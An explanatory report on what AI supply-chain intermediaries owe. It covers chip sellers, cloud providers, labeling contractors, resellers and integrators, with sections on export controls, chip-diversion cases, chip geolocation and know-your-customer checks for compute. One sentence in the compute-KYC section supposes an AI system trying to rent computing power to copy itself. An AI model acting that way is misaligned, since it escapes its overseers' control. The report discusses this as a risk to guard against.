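# Safety Duties of AI Supply Chain Intermediaries: Compute Vendors, Cloud Resellers, Data-Labeling Contractors and Integrators

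## Who are the intermediaries in the AI supply chain, and what can they be held to?

The AI supply chain is the network of organizations whose goods and services go into an AI system before anyone uses it. Its central firms are the few frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Intermediaries supply, resell or build on AI inputs or models, and do not train frontier models in that role. Some sell the specialized chips on which models run. Others rent out processing power (compute), recruit people to write and check training data, resell access to finished models, or build products with them. Firms nearer the raw inputs are upstream, and firms nearer the end user are downstream.

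Intermediaries in the AI supply chain raise two kinds of safety concern. Their goods may end up with someone who intends harm or whom a government has barred from having them. They may also do poor work, such as labeling a dataset badly or building a product carelessly, and pass the faults on to people who have never heard of the supplier. What an intermediary can be held to under the law, a contract or ordinary good practice depends on its role.

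### One chatbot, from chip to user

Take an invented product: a chatbot on the website of a pharmacy chain, which answers customers' questions about medicines.

A chip seller ships servers full of AI chips to a cloud company, which installs them in its data centers and rents them out. This makes the cloud company a compute provider. A frontier developer rents thousands of the chips for months to train a model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, billions of them or more, until its output fits a huge body of examples.

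After that process, a model can continue a text but is not yet very good at answering people, so the developer also hires a data-labeling contractor. The contractor recruits workers, perhaps including some pharmacists, to write good answers and mark the better of two answers from the model. The developer uses their work for fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training that adapts a trained model to a narrower purpose or style.

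Once the model is on sale, a reseller buys access to it and sells that access under its own customer accounts, with its own billing and support. One of its customers is an integrator, a software firm that turns the model into a product. The integrator writes the chatbot's standing instructions, connects it to a database of drug leaflets and may fine-tune the model again on old pharmacy enquiries. The pharmacy chain, which uses the product in its own work, is the deployer. When a pharmacy customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, her question passes through the integrator's software and the reseller's account to chips in a data center, where the model computes a reply. Running a finished model in this way is called inference. Every question requires it, so the compute provider is involved when the model is used as well as when it is trained.

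AI supply chains are seldom linear. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, Brown (2023) distinguishes between systems that an organization builds in-house, systems that call another company's model over a software interface, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for one customer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that several firms may also adapt the same model, one after another or side by side.

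Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort participants in the AI supply chain into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users. They reserve "intermediary" for specialist services, such as data processing or monitoring, that sit between other firms' products and rarely deal with end users. A discussion of safety duties needs a wider definition that includes chip sellers and cloud companies, because they can stop some dangers that a specialist service never encounters.

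### A map of the network

Earlier studies mapped single platforms or families of models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps organizations and the ties between them. The researchers began with 36 large model providers and used a program to search Google for each company's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", for every month since November 2022. A language model read each page twice and recorded every relationship it found between two organizations, including who supplies, funds, owns or regulates whom. The dataset draws on over 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 actors. When the researchers compared 50 random entries with their sources, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that they could no longer check.

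To measure concentration, they looked at established ties between companies and asked how many of those ties belong to the best-connected tenth. They also computed the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure equal to the sum of the squares of all the firms' shares. One divided by that index gives the number of equally connected firms that would be just as concentrated. These are the results of Cen and colleagues:

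| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| All ties between companies | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |

Of the three layers, compute and hardware is the most concentrated and data the least. A rule for chip and compute suppliers could therefore reach most of the traffic by covering a few companies, while a rule for data suppliers would have to cover many more.

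The researchers also searched for chokepoints. They used an algorithm to group the actors into clusters that deal mostly with one another, then counted each actor's ties to other clusters. In compute, Nvidia has the most such ties, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. If a company in that position fails or refuses to sell, the effect spreads to clusters that otherwise have little contact. The researchers separately ranked actors by how far upstream they are. The chip manufacturer TSMC is at the top, with several compute providers close behind, and United States government buyers are near the bottom alongside Uber and Salesforce.

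These figures count publicly reported relationships, not sales, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting firms by revenue would show more concentration. The searches were in English and missed private deals. The most important limitation is the choice of the 36 starting companies. They include Nvidia but not AMD, Intel or TSMC, so part of Nvidia's lead reflects where the search began. In the data layer, all ten of the top bridging companies come from the starting list. None is a labeling contractor, although the dataset records that Scale AI, a large one, has supplied OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The map is a fair guide to the companies around the large model makers but covers the labeling trade poorly.

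The trend in concentration is less clear than the researchers suggest. They conclude that concentration is rising because the top tenth's share has grown since about the end of 2023. But the equivalent number of equal firms has also drifted upward, which by their own definition points toward a more even network.

### Duties follow the role

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are all on that starting list of model providers, and all four sell chips or compute to others. Other companies have more than one role too. Meta trains its own models and has a $10 billion cloud contract with Google. It also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose customers have included Meta's rivals. ByteDance makes its own models and has used OpenAI's through a license from Microsoft's cloud.

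In such a network, duties have to attach to what a company is doing in a given transaction, not to its name or general line of business. When Microsoft rents out chips, it has the duties of a compute provider. When it sells access to OpenAI's models, it has the duties of a reseller, and when it trains its own model, it has the duties of a developer. Developers' duties are a separate subject, so Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are considered here only as suppliers. The European Union's AI Act also assigns obligations by role, using categories such as "provider" and "deployer".

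### Where a duty can come from

Statutes are the most direct source of duties. A legislature imposes the duty and an authority enforces it, usually with fines. Export control is a special branch of this law that restricts sending listed goods and technology abroad, and sometimes using them for particular purposes, unless the seller first obtains a license. It affects chip sellers most and the pharmacy very little.

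Tort law lets an injured person sue after the harm has happened. The most common claim is negligence, in which a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Product liability is stricter in many countries, where the maker or seller of a defective product may have to pay even without proof of carelessness. How far it covers software or online services varies by jurisdiction.

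Contracts set many of the intermediaries' day-to-day duties, but they bind only the parties to them. Suppliers extend their terms with flow-down clauses, which require a buyer to impose the same terms on its own customers. A frontier developer can therefore forbid certain uses by a pharmacy it has never dealt with. The pharmacy's customer with the blood-pressure tablets has signed none of these contracts and will usually struggle to enforce them.

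Voluntary standards are not binding on their own, though a contract may adopt one, and a court may treat one as evidence of what careful firms do. Brown's account of the mineral supply chain shows their weakness. Big technology companies had codes of conduct for their mineral suppliers, and an industry audit scheme existed. Yet in 2021 Brazil's federal police found that companies had been taking illegal gold from the land of the Kayapó people since 2015, and some of it may have gone into phones, tablets and game consoles. Brown observes that good sourcing standards were available, but companies need incentives to adopt them.

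### Knowledge and power

A duty, whatever its source, is reasonable only if the firm can know of the danger and do something about it. Reed and colleagues take this test from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only where one party has both the knowledge and the control. AI supply chains tend to split the two between different parties. Developers know their models' weak points but not how others will use the models. The firms that adapt a model for a particular setting are often smaller and less expert. Users know the setting best but may never learn of a fault that someone upstream has already found.

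Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. The chip seller could not have known about the error or prevented it. The labeling contractor may know that the people rating medical answers had no medical training, which is hard to see from outside. The integrator could have connected the chatbot to a current list of drug interactions and tested it, and the pharmacy employs people who would have spotted the error at once.

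Now suppose the danger is a front company buying chips for a buyer under embargo. The pharmacy and the integrator are no longer relevant. The seller that took the order and saw the paperwork has the facts and can refuse the sale. This is the reasoning behind know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier verifies who a customer is and what it wants.

If a firm owes a duty only for what it knows, it benefits from not investigating. Under negligence law, courts ask what the firm should have foreseen, and other rules require firms to find out, but neither approach fully solves the problem. Reed and colleagues give three causes of ignorance in these supply chains: firms keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realize that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when components from different firms are combined. A duty to share information would remove the first cause but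 do little about the other two, because there is not yet any information to share. Those require testing the assembled product.

They propose leaving the main responsibility with the regulated user, such as a bank, and adding duties for suppliers according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent. Microsoft, one of the largest suppliers, helped fund the research, but that is not a strong reason to discount the proposal, since it would widen suppliers' responsibilities.

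Power, like knowledge, is unevenly distributed along the supply chain. Brown notes that a small British company selling an AI service to the public may lack both the access and the skill to fix a fault in the underlying model. It needs information from its suppliers and a way to report problems to them. Hopkins and colleagues argue that the lack of planning in these supply chains encourages every participant to take on only a minimal share of responsibility, and that this benefits the most powerful participants most.

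### The OECD's guidance

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, approved its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in January 2026 (OECD, 2026). The guidance is the broadest official statement that suppliers of inputs also have duties. It defines due diligence as the process by which a company finds, prevents and reduces the harm connected with its business, and accounts for what it has done. The process has six steps: build responsible conduct into company policy, identify harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help repair the damage.

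The OECD sorts companies by activity into three groups: suppliers of inputs, firms that design, build or operate AI systems, and users. The suppliers include data-annotation services, compute and cloud providers, and chip manufacturers and distributors. A company can belong to several groups. The OECD expects companies in all three groups, including suppliers, to address harm they may cause through their own operations, products and services.

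How much a company must do about a harm depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it substantially, or is directly linked to it through a business partner. In one OECD example, a company developing a tool to detect skin cancer buys images from a labeling firm whose workers suffer mental harm from graphic material and get no support. The labeling firm causes the harm. The developer is directly linked to it and should use its influence as a buyer to bring about a change. If the developer keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm.

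A seller can also contribute to harm, and the same test of knowledge and power applies. In an OECD example, a firm sells software for monitoring workers, with few safeguards, to a company with a record of unlawful union-busting. The firm has substantially facilitated the harm that follows. If a university buys the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not done so, because nothing about the customer or its stated use gave the seller reason to expect it.

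The OECD advises suppliers of inputs to find out which of their customers develop AI and what kinds of system they develop. If a customer looks high-risk, the supplier should ask what standards it has committed to, which risks it has found and what it is doing about them. If the answers fall short, the supplier should press for more. It can do so through contract terms, conditions on future orders, or restrictions on updates and server access, and can end the relationship as a last resort. The OECD acknowledges that most of its examples concern the firms that build and operate AI systems, and it sets no threshold for when a compute provider should turn a customer away.

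The OECD also suggests that companies focus their checks on "control points", the few firms with ties to many others, and names semiconductor manufacturers among them. That fits the concentration Cen and colleagues found in hardware. But the OECD concedes that buyers would find it hard to leave such suppliers, so a chip maker has far more leverage over its customers than they have over it.

The OECD's guidance is not law, and the OECD keeps its recommendations separate from legal liability. It warns companies not to use the guidance as a blueprint for compliance, although lawmakers increasingly write similar expectations into statutes. Governments that adhere to the OECD's rules for multinational companies run National Contact Points, which handle complaints against companies. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Australia's contact point (AusNCP) calls the OECD's guidance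 the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the final text does not name many of AI's human and environmental risks, but still finds it useful.

One of its principles, which applies to every intermediary, is that each company should do its own part and not shift its responsibility to another. A cloud company must check its customers even if the developer has a safety team, and the developer cannot leave the treatment of data workers entirely to the contractor that hires them.

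## What must sellers of AI chips and servers check about their buyers?

Before a sale, a seller of AI chips or servers must establish what the goods are, where they are going, who will receive them and how the recipient will use them. For American technology, these requirements come from the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The rules still apply to the goods after the first sale, so a distributor in Singapore needs a license to resell a server to China, just as the manufacturer in California would.

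### Licenses, knowledge and red flags

Exporting an advanced AI chip to China requires a license, whatever the seller knows or believes. BIS can fine a company for shipping without one, even by honest mistake, and a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But smuggling often starts with a sale that needs no license, as when a server goes lawfully to a company in Southeast Asia and is later sent on to China. (This route narrowed in November 2026, when a Commerce rule on remote access added license requirements for five more countries.) In such a sale, the seller's liability depends mostly on what it knew. Many end-use controls, which require a license because of what an item will be used for, also depend on the seller's knowledge. For example, a seller may need a license for ordinary goods if it knows the buyer will use them to make chemical weapons.

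The regulations define "knowledge" broadly so that sellers gain nothing by not investigating. The term covers both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is the case or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards facts it has or willfully avoids learning facts (often called willful blindness). BIS's guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to keep customers from discussing the real destination. Such a policy does not protect a company and usually makes its position worse.

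A red flag is a sign that goods may be headed for a forbidden place, user or use. BIS's list includes a customer with little or no business background, a product that does not fit the customer's line of work, an offer of cash for something very expensive, a refusal of routine installation or maintenance, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller that notices a red flag has to ask questions and resolve the doubt before it ships. If it cannot, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. A seller that finds no red flags can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it, so companies are careful about using the phrase "no red flags".

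Sellers are not automatically liable for everything a buyer does later. A buyer that sends chips on to China without a license commits its own violation. The original seller shares liability if it helped or if it knew, in the broad sense, that the transfer was coming. The regulations also forbid selling, financing, storing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A manufacturer that learns of a diversion after delivery therefore cannot simply keep supplying spare parts.

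### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed license applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", which made approval very unlikely. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, moved applications that meet every condition to case-by-case review, but meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a license.

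The first two conditions limit the chip itself. Its total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000. TPP is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over 30,000. The second condition caps memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters most for inference, because the chip has to read the model's internal numbers again for each piece of text the model produces. The H200 reaches about 4,800 gigabytes per second and the MI325X about 6,000.

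The exporter must then certify a list of further points, which serve different purposes.

| What the exporter must show | Main concern |
|---|---|
| The chip's specifications, any changes to them since launch, and the number of units shipped to US customers | Security and supply |
| Exports will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for US users | Supply |
| Processing power sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of what US customers have received in the same product | Supply |
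| No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and no barred party, even by remote access | Security and safety |
| A description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures | Security |
| A list of intended remote users with ties to eight named places | Security |
| A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users | Security |
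| The physical security of the buyer's site | Security |
| An independent US laboratory reviews every shipment | Security |

The 50% cap applies to each product separately. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s since the chip went on sale, the exporter could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises with every American sale, so it does not set a fixed limit on China's total computing power. It discourages chips designed only for the Chinese market, because a chip with no American sales would have an allowance of zero. The rule also covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

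The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, and have no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may test a sample from each batch. It confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, which guards against a seller shipping a stronger chip under a weaker one's name. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so they must pass through the United States before they can go to China. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from any other country.

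The conditions about the buyer are less exacting. BIS refers to "rigorous" KYC procedures in its explanation of the rule, but the binding text only requires the exporter to get a description of them from the buyer and submit it. BIS sets no minimum content, although it promises to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications. The list of remote users covers customers who would use the chips over the internet from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is based in one of those places. It can include only the users the buyer expects when the application is made. BIS estimated that the rule would add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of form-filling in total, or 17 minutes per application. This estimate leaves out the work behind the form, but BIS still does not seem to have expected much documentation.

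Apart from the ban on weapons uses, no condition addresses the dangers of AI systems a buyer might build. A Chinese developer could train a highly capable model on licensed H200s without testing it and still meet every condition. The rule protects a military and commercial lead, and its benefit for AI safety is at most indirect.

### Chinese companies outside China

Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in Beijing anywhere in the world, including at a data center in Malaysia. This requirement came into doubt after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The rule had absorbed the older requirement, so exporters asked whether both had lapsed.

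BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, by the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), explains that the older license requirement still applies if the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The address on the order form is therefore not enough to determine whether the requirement applies. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owners, whatever country the customer operates in.

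BIS made one exception, for "bona fide" data center operators, who may keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already have until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define the term, so a repair company must judge for itself whether its customer qualifies.

The guidance and the January rule together produce an odd result. An H200 shipped from the United States to a Chinese company in Shanghai can qualify for case-by-case review, while the same chip sent to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The difference makes some sense as a way to monitor Chinese purchases, but it also gives Chinese companies a reason to hide their ownership of foreign subsidiaries.

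### Megaspeed

Ownership is the central question in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect that some of its chips went to China.

Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer in about 2023. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, described the review to two US House committees on December 2, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026), a committee aide told Teter that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time of the review and that an apparent shell company had taken it over only days before. Teter replied that the review had found no red flags.

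According to a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Teter told the committees that Nvidia listed Megaspeed after it refused to let Nvidia check its sites in Malaysia, and that Nvidia did not tell the government of its decision.

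In 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said its checks had found that Megaspeed was legally qualified, with no sign of diversion, and that a company based outside China owned all of it, with no Chinese shareholders. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2025) disputes this and calls Megaspeed a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned cloud company. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. The legal standard is broader, because the regulations also cover a seller that was aware of a high probability of diversion or avoided finding out.

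It is debatable whether Nvidia met that standard in 2023. New cloud companies often order their first chips before they have any revenue, so the missing revenue alone is weak evidence. The change of ownership to an apparent shell within days of the review is more serious, because the license requirement depended on the ultimate owner. Given both facts, Nvidia should have investigated who was behind the shell, and it has not publicly shown that it did. Huang has also acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which raises a question about conflicts of interest at the top of the company. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by November 11, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it cooperated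 with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a count of its chips.

The "no sell" list may also have had a limited effect. News Made Clear's *US says Megaspeed chip inquiry began after suspicious activity in 2024* (2026), an AI-written summary of other outlets' reporting, cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after the listing. The trade records do not identify the supplier. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors, server makers and regional partners, according to a second Tom's Hardware article. If those firms do not also refuse the customer, a chip maker's list stops only the chip maker's own sales. A flow-down clause could extend the refusal to those firms, and BIS could extend it to every seller by putting the customer on a binding government list.

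### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In the second case, prosecutors allege that people inside a server maker arranged the diversion. In an indictment unsealed in federal court in Manhattan on March 19, 2026, they accuse three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company. Prosecutors value the technology in the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion or more.

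Liaw and a second defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, allegedly worked with brokers and with customers in China to place the orders. According to CFO Dive, workers usually assembled the servers in the United States. The manufacturer shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to a company in Southeast Asia, which was the customer on paper. Prosecutors say the servers then went on to China.

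The indictment alleges that the third defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker also prepared for someone to visit the warehouse and count the machines, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Surveillance cameras recorded the two using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers from genuine server boxes, which they then attached to dummies. An inspector who compared the stickers with a delivery list would have found no discrepancy, and would have had to switch the machines on to detect the fraud.

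Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that it cooperated with investigators, that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and that it runs a robust compliance program. One of the three defendants has pleaded guilty, and the charges against the other two remain allegations. American law can attribute the acts and knowledge of senior employees to their company, so prosecutors might have been able to charge Super Micro as well. The case also shows a weakness in relying on a seller's own checks, because a sales executive with a stake in an order may not want to discover the truth about the customer.

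Nvidia had reason to worry about this channel before the indictment. According to a December 2024 report cited by Fortune (2025), it had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had the servers they had bought. Requiring such audits is a sensible use of a large supplier's influence, but if the allegations are true, Nvidia left part of the auditing to a firm whose co-founder was involved in the diversion.

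Prosecutors have brought several other cases. The joint statement on Megaspeed lists seventeen defendants in six investigations under the second Trump administration. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, summarized in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), lists schemes involving $160 million in H100 and H200 chips and $510 million in servers. Warren contrasted these with Huang's earlier public claim that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that by December 3, 2026, Huang was telling senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. That admission will make it harder for Nvidia to treat a suspicious order as an isolated case.

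### Can a chip prove where it is?

Both cases depend on where the chips went after delivery, which paperwork cannot establish. Teter told the House committees that Nvidia's products have no built-in tracking mechanism, and compared them to Toyota trucks that end up with the militant group ISIS. Unlike a truck, a data-center chip is usually connected to a network, and the time it takes to answer a message limits how far it can be from the sender.

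A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther from the landmark than half the round-trip time multiplied by that speed.

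If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The realistic limit is nearer 400 kilometers, because signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. Malaysia's main data-center region, just across the strait, is within that radius. Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, is far outside it, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A second landmark gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

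The method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but it cannot prove that a chip has been smuggled. Congested networks and indirect cable routes slow a reply and make the chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate. A smuggler cannot make a distant chip look near by relaying the message, because the relay adds travel time. The smuggler would need to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device close to the landmark, or tamper with the landmark itself. The easiest way to evade the check is to disconnect the chip, and then the only clue is that it stops replying.

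In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared ways of verifying location. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* ranks these timing checks, or "pings", above other geolocation methods, inventory software and inspections by video or mail. It recommends combining pings with physical visits to follow up suspicious results. CSET judges the cost feasible but not trivial, and expects the system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. To limit conflicts of interest, it recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, and that one body track where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. A chip maker that relied on its distributors' records would not have this information about where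 each chip should be.

Nvidia already offers something similar in its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers over 100,000 chips so far, about six times the number that Megaspeed reportedly imported in a single month. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for non-U.S. "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The requirement applies to companies like Megaspeed but not to buyers that are not cloud providers, and customers still run the software themselves. Huang testified that Fleet Intelligence can help against smuggling but that no company can stop it alone.

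The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to the legislative tracker Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. In mid-November it was still one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

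The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. The company already sells chips with software that estimates their location, so the claim that the mandates are infeasible looks weak, at least for a basic version.

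Security is a better objection. A location feature adds a secret key, new code and an outside connection to every chip, and a flaw in any of them might let an attacker into law-abiding data centers. The records would also show where a country's computing power is. The risk depends heavily on the design, since a chip that only answers pings gives an attacker far less to exploit than one that can be switched off remotely, and the timing method doesn't require a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That claim is easier to accept if the landmarks record only a chip's identity and response time than if the system also collects data from the customer's servers, as Fleet Intelligence does.

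## How would know-your-customer checks for computing power work?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing power, an idea taken from banking, would make use of a compute provider's ongoing relationship with its customers. The provider measures each customer's usage for billing and can end the service at any time, whereas a chip seller loses most of its control over a chip at delivery.

### How banks do it

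Before opening an account for a trading company, an American bank has to identify the company from its registration papers and find its beneficial owners, the people who really own or control it. The bank rates each customer's risk and investigates the riskier ones more closely, sometimes by commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. While the account is open, the bank checks whether payments fit the business the customer described, and reports those that don't to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the part of the US Treasury that enforces these rules.

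Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that few banks followed the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

### The scheme for computing power

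Egan and Heim want the US government to require similar checks from compute providers, most of which are cloud companies. Their proposal could also cover companies that train models in their own data centers. Microsoft had already called for a similar requirement in May 2023.

The full checks would apply only to customers whose computing use reached a threshold, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations and its cost at about $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have reached the threshold. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It could lower it if developers learned to do more with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the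 risks.

The provider keeps a running total of each customer's computing use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold before the checks are complete, the provider cuts off access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases. Most customers use far less computing power than a frontier developer, and a customer that needs thousands of chips usually has to book them through a sales team.

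The provider would collect the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also collect the aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number of key staff and beneficial owners. It would check all this against government registries. The customer would describe its purpose in general terms and disclose anyone to whom it sublets the computing power. The provider would then watch for use that does not match that purpose, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

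Providers would report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Signs of high risk include being on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods), having owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, and having unexplained funding. Requesting much more computing power than today's leading models need is another sign, because it could be an early sign of a jump in capability. Providers would also record which customers they accepted and refused. Egan and Heim also consider an AI system that tries to rent computing power to copy itself, which a provider would turn away if it required customers to be real legal entities.

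They prefer this to a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds because a rental is easier to control than a chip. A seller cannot take back an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster. A rental provides computing power only while it lasts. The government could let a Chinese university rent a few chips, refuse a large cluster to a military contractor, and change the limits the following month. But cutting off a customer does not undo the training it has already done, because the customer can download a finished model and run it elsewhere.

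### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats know-your-customer checks as one part of a larger regulatory role for compute providers. It compares providers to airlines, which governments already require to check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. Providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

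As a securer, the provider protects customers' models from theft with locked buildings, firewalls and barriers between different customers' machines. Heim and colleagues judge that good providers can already stop opportunistic thieves if customers also protect their own systems, but cannot stop skilled state-backed hackers.

Keeping customer records helps investigators after something has gone wrong. If an AI system causes a large financial loss, the provider could tell them who rented the machines that trained or ran it. This is the least demanding role for providers, which already keep most of the data for billing and fraud prevention.

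Verification means comparing what customers declare with what they do. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a threshold. A start-up rents 20,000 chips and declares that it will use them to train several small models, but the chips then run as a single cluster for two months. The provider can ask for an explanation and, if the answer is inadequate, inform the regulator.

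To enforce the rules, a provider could refuse to start a large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government, or it could slow or suspend the customer's account. Heim and colleagues consider it easy to cut off a whole account, but a provider cannot block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. They want formal rules on who decides and a process for appeal. These safeguards matter because a mistaken cutoff could shut down a product that thousands of people use.

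### Telling training from inference

Providers normally promise not to read their customers' files, and a verifier does not need to read them because training and inference make different demands on the machines. In training, thousands of chips share one calculation and exchange results after every step, while in inference small groups of chips answer separate questions. Heim and colleagues list the signs of a large training run, which are easiest to see when compared with those of an ordinary chatbot service.

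| What the provider can see | Training a very large model | Answering users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware ordered | Tens of thousands of chips on one fast network | Smaller groups of chips, which can be far apart |
| Chip activity | Fairly constant for weeks | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular patterns | Lighter, mostly within each group |
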